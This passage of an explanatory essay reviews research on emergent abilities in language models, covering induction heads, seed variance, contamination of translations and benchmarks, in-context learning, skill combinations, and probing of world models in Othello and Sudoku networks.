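training tokens, where $B$ is the number of passages the model processes per update of its weights and $C$ is the length of each passage in tokens. Predicted and observed values correlated at 0.986 for models of 50 million to 7 billion weights, and model size made no significant difference. With longer passages, the heads formed after more tokens but fewer updates, which Aoyama and colleagues attribute to the larger amount of text in each update. They also varied the share of passages that contained repeated word pairs. More repetition made the heads develop faster once they had begun to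 form, but had no significant effect on when they began. With passages of 16 tokens or fewer, no induction heads formed at all.

Induction heads can form suddenly without a sudden cause in the training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the texts that contributed most to these heads were spread evenly throughout training. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the texts in the critical window.

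(Such abrupt learning differs from *grokking*, in which a model already fits its training examples and only much later begins to succeed on new ones.)

### One size, two outcomes

The result of a training run depends partly on its *random seed*, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training data. Most plots of ability against size show only one seed per size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers at each of many sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The smallest models all failed. At intermediate sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed, with few in between.

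As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, and so did the accuracy of those runs. But the most common result jumped once successes outnumbered failures. Someone who trains one model per size will see a jump if the runs switch from failing to succeeding between sizes, and a gentle slope if they all stay in the same group. On a counting task, runs with the same data and settings but different random seeds produced both kinds of curve.

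A network still needs a minimum size to learn an ability. In the addition experiments, successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two heads per layer when the team varied the width instead. One-layer models never learned to count beyond the lengths they had trained on, however wide they were. These minimum sizes are well below the sizes at which most runs succeed, so a threshold estimated from single runs will usually be too high.

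Because pretraining a large model hundreds of times would be far too expensive, Zhao and colleagues took the 0.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, and retrained it 80 times on news mixed with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When the questions made up 5% of the text, most runs scored near zero. At 10%, some runs still scored near zero while others reached 25% or more. Guessing gives 25%, so the split was mainly between models that had learned to answer in the required format and models that had not. The 1.5-billion-weight model learned the format in every run at 10%. The same split appeared when the team measured loss, so the scoring rule had not created it.

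An experiment on English grammar shows that a model can fail a test because it has learned a different rule. Small models had to turn sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. Most six-layer models moved the main verb's auxiliary and scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently moved the first auxiliary, producing "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" That rule also fitted all the question examples in their training data. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70% and followed neither rule consistently.

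Comparing two architectures with one trial run of each could be badly misleading near such a threshold, because an unlucky random seed may make the better architecture perform worse.

### Patching attention into an earlier checkpoint

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the work on induction heads with the work on seeds. It uses Pythia, a family of open models from the non-profit group EleutherAI, in five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. Each size has ten complete training runs with different seeds, most of them from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025).

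Baherwani and colleagues tested the models on four tasks: copying a string, finishing a word that had occurred earlier in the prompt, continuing a numbered list, and naming the recipient in a sentence in which John gives something to Mary. They counted an ability as present once the right token was the model's most probable next token. On string copying, all ten runs succeeded by the end of training at 160 and 410 million weights, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. Among successful runs, the ability appeared at widely different times, though earlier on average in larger models.

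In each run, the probability of the right token stayed very low for a long time, then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints. For most of the 300-billion-token training run, checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart, so the change may have been less sudden than it looks. Measuring probability instead of loss also makes a change look more sudden. If the loss on a token falls steadily from 6 to 4 to 2 to 0, its probability rises from 0.002 to 0.02 to 0.14 to 1.

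The stronger evidence comes from *patching*, which means copying internal values from one model or run into another to see what effect they have. Baherwani and colleagues took the first checkpoint that gave the right answer and the one just before it, and ran both on the same prompt. They replaced one head's attention pattern in the older checkpoint with the newer checkpoint's, changing nothing else, and measured how much the probability of the right token rose. They did this for every head, then patched the most effective ones together, up to 16 at a time. This brought out the ability in the older checkpoint and closed most of the gap to the newer one. Patching more heads had a larger effect, so the change was not confined to a single head.

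Some of the patterns were easy to interpret. On string copying, one head came to attend to the previous token and another to the token that should come next, much like the two heads in an induction circuit. In the sentence about John and Mary, one head shifted most of its attention from John to Mary.

The patched patterns come from a model that already solves the prompt, and the researchers chose the heads by their effect on that same prompt. Patching therefore supplies the older model with the positions to attend to. But the older model could use the information from those positions, so its other weights were largely ready and it lacked the attention patterns. The same heads also tend to recur across strings. In the 410-million-weight models, the sets of 16 heads chosen for different strings shared on average 23% of their combined members, compared with about 5% for randomly chosen sets.

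### Context length, sparsity and the choice of architecture

Natural text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues built two artificial tasks that each have one. In the **linear map** task, the model reads 16 random bits and must produce 16 more. Each new bit encodes whether the number of ones among three particular input bits is odd or even, and the model has to work out which three. In the **cellular automaton** task, the model reads successive rows of coloured cells. A lookup table determines each cell's colour from three neighbouring cells in the row above. There are up to 256 possible tables, and the model must infer from earlier rows which one applies.

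On the linear map, a one-layer transformer learned in steps. The loss dropped each time the model learned one output bit, and in the drop that the team examined, two heads focused on the right inputs at the same time. The order and timing of the drops varied with the random seed. When the researchers raised the attention scores of the correct positions, the plateaus disappeared and the model learned almost immediately. Finding the right inputs was therefore the slow part, and the model learned the calculation easily once it had them.

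Two properties made a pattern hard to find:

- **Context length.** With 8 input bits, the model could learn any linear map. With 32, it learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps except maps that used a single bit or all of them. On the cellular automaton, wider rows lengthened the plateau until, at 512 cells, no model made progress. With the attention bonus, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at any width.
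- **Sparsity.** This is the share of the input that matters for each output. Patterns that used about half of the bits were the hardest. A probable reason is that there are more of them to choose from, since one can pick 3 bits out of 16 in 560 ways but 8 bits in 12,870.

The team then varied the architecture:

| Change | Linear map | Cellular automaton |
|---|---|---|
| More heads of the same size | Lower loss | Lower loss |
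| Same total width divided into 128 tiny heads | Learns quickly | Learns more slowly |
| More layers | No gain, or much worse | Better when there are many lookup tables |
| MLP-Mixer in place of a transformer | About ten times faster | Worse |
| Mamba, Gated DeltaNet or RWKV | Worse | Worse |

More heads may help because each one is another chance to find the right pattern. On the cellular automaton task, though, a head must also be large enough to hold information about the lookup table, so very small heads are a handicap.

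MLP-Mixer replaces attention with a learned mixture of positions that stays the same for every input. That suits the linear map, where the relevant positions never change, and MLP-Mixer was the only design to make progress on the map with 32 bits. On the cellular automaton, it had to learn the same three-cell window separately for each position, whereas attention can express it once for all positions. Mamba, Gated DeltaNet and RWKV carry a summary of the past forward instead of comparing every pair of positions, and this gave them no advantage on either task.

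In language, the relevant word can be anywhere, so MLP-Mixer's success is little direct evidence about language models. It does show that how hard a pattern is to learn depends on the architecture, not just on the task. Baherwani and colleagues suggest looking for a design that learns positional patterns as quickly as MLP-Mixer and still adapts to the content of the text. They acknowledge that their language models had fewer than a billion weights and that the abilities were elementary. Patterns that depend on content, such as those of induction heads, may also behave differently from the positional ones in their artificial tasks.

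### How many jumps add up to a smooth curve

If abilities arrive abruptly, the overall loss might be expected to fall in steps, yet it falls smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation. Suppose that prediction depends on a long list of separate pieces of knowledge or technique, which they call *quanta*, and that a model has either learned a given quantum or not. Suppose also that it learns the most frequently useful ones first, and that the share of tokens for which the $k$-th quantum matters follows a power law, $p_k\propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. If learning a quantum lowers the loss on its tokens from $\ell_0$ to $\ell_1$, a model that has learned the first $n$ has an average loss of

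$$L_n=\ell_1+(\ell_0-\ell_1)\sum_{k>n}p_k,\qquad\text{where}\quad \sum_{k>n}p_k\;\propto\; n^{-\alpha}.$$

The sum covers the quanta the network has not yet learned. Learning each one lowers the loss by a small step, and there are so many steps that the total looks like a smooth power law. If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, then $n$, the number of quanta learned, is proportional to model size, and loss falls with size at the same exponent as it does with $n$. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for the Pythia models, which means that doubling a model's size cuts its reducible loss by about 6%.

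Induction heads visibly change the loss curve because repeated words are common in text. Most abilities, such as arithmetic, affect too few tokens to do so.

Michaud and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism on 500 artificial subtasks with power-law frequencies. A network learned each subtask suddenly, while its average loss fell smoothly. Because they built the separate subtasks into the data, this shows only that the explanation can work. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. This fits the theory if most tokens depend on many quanta, but it also fits gradual learning. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

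Other theories also predict a smooth loss curve, so observing one doesn't show which theory is right. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), the quanta have the same power-law frequencies, but networks learn many of them gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training time. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still draws on the quantization model to explain why larger models gain less when fresh text is limited.

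A more direct test is to look for hidden jumps within a single training run. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split the change in loss by example and by the direction in which the weights moved. They then grouped examples whose loss dropped at the same time. In a small model trained on three-digit sums, the examples' ordinary loss curves revealed only which digit the model was predicting. After the split by direction, the groups also revealed when the model learned to carry a 1, a separate step in learning that the ordinary curves did not show.

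### Random timing and a stable order

The quantization model treats the quanta as independent, but some abilities build on others. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether models acquire abilities in a regular order. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as capitalising or translating a word, and 38 tasks that chain simple ones, such as translating a word and then capitalising it. They ran the tasks on checkpoints of models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, and noted when accuracy on each task first reached 80%.

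The order in which abilities appeared had an average rank correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models, where 1 would mean identical orders. Copying and simple pronoun questions came early, followed by changes of case, then word forms such as plurals, then translation. Tasks that combined others mostly came late. In 54 of 76 comparisons, a combined task appeared no earlier than its components. The agreement between models depends on using a fixed score as the threshold for having an ability. When Liu and colleagues instead used a fraction of each model's own best score, the correlation fell to about 0.5. They argue that a weak model can reach half of its best score without being able to do the task. That is reasonable, but the result is less robust than the 0.81 correlation suggests.

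Liu and colleagues also predicted the learning curves of combined tasks from the models' internals. For each task, they averaged the internal vectors that a model produced just before a correct answer. They then used the learning curves of tasks with similar vectors to estimate the curve of a held-out task. The estimates accounted for 68 to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. This suggests that tasks a model handles in similar ways internally also develop together. It isn't a forecast of future abilities, because the vectors come from prompts that the model already answers correctly. When the estimate used only simple tasks, the errors grew considerably, so knowing how a model learns the parts is not enough to predict how it learns the combination.

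Differences in measurement resolution partly explain how abilities can appear in a stable order despite the random arrival times in the Pythia runs. Liu and colleagues used checkpoints about 20 billion tokens apart and scored each task on a set of questions, while Baherwani and colleagues followed single prompts at intervals of about 2 billion tokens. The coarser measurement could hide much of the scatter between seeds. A correlation of 0.81 also allows neighbouring tasks to swap places, as long as copying generally precedes translation.

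Frequency and model size probably matter too. Induction heads, which help with much of the text a model sees, form at nearly the same point in training for every seed that Aoyama and colleagues tried. Rarer or more complicated patterns give a weaker signal, and small models may not learn them. Larger models are more likely to succeed, so chance has less influence on the order in which abilities appear.

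Training can also follow a regular overall course while the details vary. Van der Wal and colleagues found that Pythia runs with different seeds went through the same broad phases, with only two clear outliers among 50 runs, but finished models of the same size agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice questions. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) similarly found that in three models of about a billion weights, the number of induction heads settled within the first 6 to 25 billion tokens, but which heads acted as induction heads kept changing.

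This reconciliation is plausible but untested, since Liu and colleagues did not compare different seeds of the same model. Running their tasks on all ten seeds of each small Pythia model would measure how much of the order stays the same across seeds. The checkpoints are public, so the test would require no new training.

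## Was the ability already in the training text or the prompt?

The second premise of the argument from abilities to architecture is that nobody trained the model for the task. One way to check this is to search the training text for examples of the task. A stronger test is to remove those examples, train a new model, and see whether it still has the ability. Retraining takes a lot of compute, but several teams have done it for translation.

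### Accidental translations

Google's PaLM translates well, although its developers did not deliberately give it translation examples. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023), Briakou, Cherry and Foster searched PaLM's 780 billion tokens of training text for translations included by accident. They used a language tagger to find passages that mixed English with one of 44 other languages. They then searched these passages for pairs of sentences with the same meaning, using a model that gives a sentence and its translation similar vectors.

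Only 0.34% of the passages contained a translation, but that came to more than 30 million translated pairs. Every language had at least thousands of pairs, and the most common ones had more than a million each. The pairs were good quality too. An ordinary translation system trained on 3.3 million of the French–English pairs scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection.

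To see how much the accidental translations mattered, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models on samples of the same text. They replaced the examples that contained translations, 0.5% of the total, with other bilingual text, and then replaced all bilingual text with text in single languages. These are the BLEU scores for translating French, German, Italian and Spanish into English:

| Training text | 1 billion weights, no examples in prompt | 1 billion, five examples | 8 billion, no examples | 8 billion, five examples |
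|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 12.5 | 14.8 | 24.0 | 30.4 |
| No translations | 5.1 | 8.9 | 22.2 | 27.4 |
| No bilingual text | 3.9 | 6.1 | 22.4 | 25.9 |

Removing the translations lowered the smaller model's score without examples by more than half, and the larger model's by less than a tenth. The filters miss some translations, and a larger model may learn more from the ones that remain, so this trend doesn't show that PaLM itself, with 540 billion weights, hardly needed translations. An 8-billion-weight model that the team trained only on text tagged as English still scored 17.3, though only languages in the Latin script contributed to that score. It may have used stray foreign text, or the resemblance between related languages.

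In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.35 billion weights from scratch on English plus French, German or Spanish to find out which bilingual documents matter for translation. Removing every bilingual document, about 2% of the text, cut the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. Restoring only the documents with aligned translations, roughly 0.3% of the text, raised it to 20.2. Restoring only the far more numerous documents that mix languages without translating, such as forum posts, raised it to just 12.4. Without bilingual documents, the models kept the gist of a sentence but lost details. For example, one German translation said that students should receive a grant but left out "immediately".

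These models were about the size of the smaller of Briakou's two, so the results don't show whether the effect fades in larger models. After the removal, scores fell by only about 10% when the passage was in one language and the question in another, and scores on tests of understanding and reasoning changed by at most 4%. Relating two languages without training on text that puts them side by side is a much stronger candidate for an untrained ability than translation is.

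The timing of translations in training also matters. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) put all of them at the start, and the model's ability to translate disappeared once they ran out. Finding a task in a corpus therefore doesn't prove that the finished model learned it, so the removal experiments are stronger evidence than the count of 30 million. In later training for Southeast Asian languages, *OpenSeal* (2026) similarly replaced true translations with ordinary multilingual text. Scores fell from 31.1 to 22.0 for translation out of English and from 38.0 to 23.2 for translation into English.

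### Test questions in other words

Contamination is a more general form of the same problem, in which the training data contain the test questions. Developers usually look for it by matching strings of characters or words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked instead for *semantic duplicates*, training examples that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They studied Olmo 3, one of the few models with fully public training data, and searched all of its post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data.

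They found semantic duplicates for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a collection from programming contests, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. None of the standard filters that they tried removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. (One of the post-training datasets also contained at least 49.5% of the logic puzzles in another test, ZebraLogic, word for word. The Olmo team has since fixed this.)

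The team then measured how such duplicates affect accuracy. They took MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, and trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions, with worked solutions by a stronger model. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose just as much on the half left out of training. Training on texts that merely resembled the questions had almost no effect. Training on the reworded questions did not improve results on True Detective, a related test, but Olmo 3 was barely better than guessing there, so this is weak evidence that the gain was narrow.

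Other tests gave different results. Reworded ZebraLogic puzzles didn't help at all. Training on MBPP also raised the score on a second programming test from 55% to 67%.

In a more realistic version, Spiesberger and colleagues mixed the duplicates into ordinary post-training data at the rate they had estimated for Olmo 3, about 4 per test question in every 10,000 examples. In three models, accuracy on the unpractised half of MuSR was 10 to 11 percentage points higher than after training without duplicates. For Olmo 3, a good part of that gap arose because the comparison model got worse during training.

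These findings weaken the second premise more than the first. A model that improves on new questions of the same kind has gained an ability, but it learned that ability from examples of the task. A high score on a reasoning test is therefore poor evidence that a model developed reasoning without being trained for it.

Researchers can also use open corpora to find which stage of training a behaviour comes from. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) found that the phrase "as an AI language model" occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in a corpus close to Olmo 2's pretraining text, and between 2,400 and 2,900 times per billion in its post-training instruction examples. The habit of denial that goes with the phrase did not grow over four trillion tokens of pretraining, so post-training is the likely source. A verbal habit is easier to trace than an ability because it has a fixed wording.

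*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) attempted the harder case of tracing Olmo 2's answers to moral questions to their sources in the training data. Of the documents that a search tool retrieved for the English answers, 96.4% came from pretraining. But pretraining text makes up nearly all of the corpus, so a search for similar documents would mostly return pretraining text whatever the real source. Removing or adding data and training again still gives the strongest evidence about where abilities come from, but researchers have done this only for a few abilities in fairly small models.

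### What the prompt supplies

Another explanation is that the ability comes from the prompt. In all eight main examples of emergent abilities from 2022, the prompt included solved problems. A model that knows the language, remembers many facts and can follow a pattern might do well on such tasks without a separate ability for each one. On this view, in-context learning is the one ability that grows with scale, and the many emergent abilities are applications of it.

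Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, list the statement that emergent abilities are in-context learning among several rival definitions, and attribute it to a tacit consensus in the media. As a definition it can't be wrong, so it is more useful to treat it as a prediction. If the prompt supplies the ability, then a base model should lose the ability when the examples go. (A model with post-training is a poor test case, because its developers may have trained it to follow instructions without examples.)

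The punctuation task fits this prediction, since GPT-3 rarely succeeded at it without examples. Translation fits it less well. When PaLM translated from English into the 44 languages, it scored 31.1 without examples and 50.3 with five, on a 0-to-100 scale of character overlap. Briakou and colleagues then changed only the label before the answer. Instead of "French:", they wrote "Français:", a form they had found before accidental translations. The score without examples rose to 45.0.

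A label in the right language helped nearly three quarters as much as five examples did, mainly because PaLM then wrote in the correct language 97% of the time, up from 69%. Once the prompt contained examples, changing the label made no difference. The examples had mostly specified the task, and the ability to do it was already in the weights. In the small models, five examples could not make up for the translations missing from training.

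### Data that teach a model to use its prompt

Even if in-context learning explained every emergent ability, one could reply that nobody trained GPT-3 for in-context learning either. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, asked what kind of data produces it.

One experiment used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence showed a transformer eight images with their labels and then a ninth image to label. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels in its weights. For the test, the researchers used two characters that were not in the training data and labelled them 0 and 1 at random. The model could therefore beat chance only by using the labels given in the sequence.

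Whether the model learned to do this depended on several features of the data:

- **Clustering.** In some training sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times. In-context learning improved as the share of these sequences grew.
- **Many rare items.** It also improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer. The model needed both this and clustering.
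- **Unstable meanings.** Giving a character several possible labels, or more varied drawings, strengthened in-context learning further.

Most of these changes made the model worse at memorising labels. It did well at both memorising labels and learning from the prompt when a few characters were very common and most were rare, with frequencies roughly like those of words in natural languages. Text also has the other features. A rare name that occurs once in an article is likely to recur, and many words change meaning with the context.

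The architecture mattered as well. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and carry a summary forward, did not develop in-context learning when trained on the same data with the same number of weights. Transformers also failed to develop it when the training data lacked the right properties.

Nobody intended GPT-3's training text to have these features, so in-context learning is untrained in the intention sense. The claim is harder to defend in the data sense, because looking back at an earlier label in a clustered sequence lowers the loss, just as looking back at an earlier name does in an article. Training therefore rewarded the model for using its context, in the same way that a page of translations rewards translating. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* supports this connection in language models. It found that changing particular training texts affected the formation of the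 attention heads that continue repeated sequences.

### More combinations than training text

The best argument that models go beyond their training data concerns combinations. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, assume that understanding a passage takes several basic skills, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. (A skill in this sense is an ingredient of a task.) They start from the scaling law for DeepMind's Chinchilla models, with $N$ weights and $D$ training tokens:

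$$L(N,D)=1.61+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

The 1.61 is the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. The other two terms add up to the excess loss, and multiplying both $N$ and $D$ by ten roughly halves it.

Suppose a model misunderstands a share $\theta$ of passages, and each passage needs $k$ skills drawn at random. If the passages are joined in pairs, the model misunderstands a joined passage when it misunderstands either half, so it misunderstands at most a share $2\theta$ of them. Each joined passage involves $k$ random pairs of skills. Making the model and its training text ten times larger halves $\theta$, so the bound for joined passages falls to the smaller model's $\theta$ for single passages. The larger model therefore has the same performance guarantee on pairs of skills as the smaller model has on single skills. Another tenfold increase extends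 the guarantee to sets of four skills.

The number of sets quickly outgrows any corpus. With 1,000 skills, the number of sets of five is

$$\binom{1000}{5}\approx 8\times10^{12},$$

and with 100 topics there are about $8\times10^{14}$ ways to combine five skills and a topic. Meta trained some versions of Llama 4 on 30 trillion tokens, according to Spiesberger and colleagues, so the combinations outnumber the tokens of even that corpus by more than 25 to 1. A model that can handle most combinations can't have seen most of them.

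The count is simple, but the theory needs strong assumptions. It assumes that skills combine at random, whereas real texts favour certain mixtures, and that a model's success on questions about a passage tracks its excess loss. The guarantee covers only text of the same kind as the training text. Above all, the theory doesn't explain how a network combines skills. It relies on the scaling law for the fact that models do well on new text, then works out what this implies for combinations of skills.

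Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, turned the idea into a test. They chose 101 skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing and dueling. A model received a random topic and $k$ random skills with definitions and examples, and had to illustrate all of them in at most $k-1$ sentences. GPT-4 graded the answers and the researchers checked samples. The table gives the percentage of combinations on which the best of three attempts earned full marks:

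| Model | 2 skills | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | – |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 28 | 2 | 0 | – | – |

To estimate how many of GPT-4's successes were new, Yu and colleagues calculated the largest share of combinations that the training text could contain:

$$p_s^{\,k}\,p_t\,L,$$

where $p_s$ is the average frequency of a skill (at most 0.0144), $p_t$ that of a topic (0.0022) and $L$ the number of sentences ($5\times10^{10}$). This gives 7% for five skills and 0.1% for six. On a stricter version of the test, without the most common skills and with no credit if the answer named the skill, GPT-4 succeeded on 12% and 8%. Even if it had copied every combination in its training text, about two fifths of its successes with five skills and almost all of those with six would still be new.

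The formula assumes that skills occur independently, which the researchers confirmed only for pairs. They also had to estimate the frequencies from an open corpus because GPT-4's training data are secret. If certain skills tend to occur together, more combinations will already be in the text than the formula predicts. That could easily make the result for five skills wrong, but the result for six would be wrong only if the estimate were too low by a factor of about 80. Another weakness is that GPT-4 graded its own answers, and both graders the team tried tended to favour models from their own family.

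I think the second premise holds here in the data sense, though only in a limited way. Each skill has a Wikipedia entry, so GPT-4's training text certainly described the individual skills, but it lacked most combinations of them.

### Images, sound and proteins

Some experiments give language models data that isn't text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) relies on the fact that a model that predicts data well can also compress it. With arithmetic coding, an item the model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so an item with probability one half takes one bit and an item with probability 1/1,024 takes ten.

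"Language Modeling Is Compression" tested how well Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, could predict greyscale photographs and recorded speech cut into pieces of 2,048 bytes. Compression using its predictions reduced the images to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG, and the speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC.

Two controls help to interpret this. Llama 2, which also compressed the images, made random data 3% larger, as it should, since random data have no pattern to find. Small transformers that the team had trained only on Wikipedia roughly doubled the size of the images. Training a transformer on text is therefore not enough by itself, but those networks had at most 3.2 million weights, so either their size or their narrow training data could be to blame. (If one counts the weights as part of the compressed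 file, Llama 2's output is over 14 times larger than the original images. That makes it useless as a compressor for a gigabyte of data, but it doesn't affect the question of what the weights can do.)

Chinchilla's training data were "primarily" text, so they may have included some images or audio in encoded form. Even so, its weights did not change and it could see only the earlier part of each piece of data, so it must have learned much of the pattern from that earlier part. This again looks like in-context learning, using general methods for finding regularities in a sequence and needing little knowledge of photographs.

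*Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021) tested whether what GPT-2 learned from text is useful for other kinds of data. The researchers froze its attention and feed-forward weights and retrained only the input and output layers, the position signals and the small scaling factors between layers. On numerical computation, image classification and predicting how proteins fold, the resulting model did about as well as a transformer trained entirely for the task.

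The experiment suggests that computations learned from text can be reused on a new task. It doesn't show that GPT-2 already had the ability, because the retrained parts learned from the new task's own data. Matching a fully trained network isn't enough to establish reuse, since even a frozen transformer with random weights mixes information between positions in ways that the retrained layers might exploit. Only GPT-2's margin over such a random network measures the benefit of its training on text.

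## Can the knowledge behind an ability be found in the network?

A model that gives right answers may use a general method or a collection of shortcuts, and its scores are often consistent with both. To find out which it uses, researchers examine its *activations*, the vectors that its layers produce as it processes an input. Unlike the weights, activations change with every input. However, a powerful enough search method may itself create the patterns it appears to find in them.

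### What a probe can show

The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads one fact from the activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a game-playing model keeps track of a certain square on the board. She runs the model on thousands of games, saves the vector $x$ that one layer produces after each move, and labels each vector with the true state of the square. She then fits a *linear* probe, which estimates the probability that the square is empty:

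$$P(\text{empty}\mid x)=\sigma(w\cdot x+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probe multiplies each number in $x$ by a matching number in $w$, then adds up the results and a constant $b$. The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. Fitting changes only $w$ and $b$, not the model. If the probe is also right about new games, the activations contain the fact in a simple form. We can picture $w$ as a direction, and moving $x$ along it raises the probability that the probe gives for the square being empty.

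A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model's activations, but the model may not use it. The probe is trained on the researcher's labels, so it may find a direction that the model's later layers don't use. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations along that direction and check that the output changes as predicted.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

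The best-known case comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares, and each new disc flips the opposing discs it encloses in a line, so one move can change many squares. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares where the players placed discs, without the rules or any picture of the board.

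After training, the model's most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. On sequences it had never seen, this copy's most probable move was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained copy. Two-layer probes got only 1.7% wrong at best, compared with more than 25% on the untrained copy. Even an untrained network's activations preserve traces of the moves, so if the two-layer probes had computed the board from those traces themselves, they would have succeeded on the untrained copy too.

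To test whether the model used this board, the team edited it. They picked one square in the middle of a game and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe reported a different disc there:

$$x' = x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the probe's loss measured against the desired board and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. They repeated this in every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers also draw on unedited activations from earlier moves. If the edited board allows $N$ legal moves, the model's $N$ most probable moves should now be those. Over 1,000 cases, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game can reach, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Memorised positions can't explain that result, because the model had never met such boards.

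Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT's code for the board was not linear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear code by using different categories. The model predicts black's and white's moves in turn, and it encodes each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. Because that point of view switches with each move, no single direction represents black throughout a game. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with 75% for "black", "white" and "empty". Editing the encoded board also became simpler, since adding a multiple of one vector was enough to flip a disc, with 0.10 errors on average, or to erase it, with 0.02.

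The first linear probes failed because they were trained to detect the wrong categories, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a network lacks some information.

Even here, the model doesn't rely only on its internal board. From about the middle of the game, it often has the right set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where all 64 squares become readable. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it also has shortcuts for late positions, when a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves. Editing the internal board still changed the model's predictions in these positions, so it seems to use both the board and the shortcuts.

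The finding doesn't depend on one particular network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven kinds of language model and again found evidence of an internal board, and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) read the board from a single-layer version. These models were trained to predict legal moves, not to represent the board, which appeared nowhere in their data.

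### Rows, columns and boxes

The network's categories differed slightly from those a person would choose in the case of Othello, and they differ more in the case of Sudoku. A Sudoku player fills a grid of 81 cells so that each row, column and three-by-three box contains every digit from 1 to 9 once. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles. The trained network solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

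Linear probes for the digit in each cell peaked at 80% accuracy. Probes for whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or box were perfectly accurate in the middle layers. This fits the rules of Sudoku, which allow a digit in a cell only if the cell's row, column and box all lack it.

To test whether the model used these directions, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 positions in which the model was about to place a digit. They edited the activations to indicate that the digit was already in the target cell's row, column and box. The model's first choice changed in 99% of cases. When they made the edit in the third or fourth layer, about three quarters of the new choices were valid placements on the original grid, so the edit usually changed the model's choice without destroying its ability to find a valid placement.

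They also found individual units in the last feed-forward layer that each detect when only one digit is possible for a particular cell and then promote that digit. This comes close to the strong reading of the argument's third premise, that the weights hold a general method. But the training solutions came from a solver program that uses the same rule, so the model had many examples of the method to learn from.

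### Accurate directions from an incoherent map

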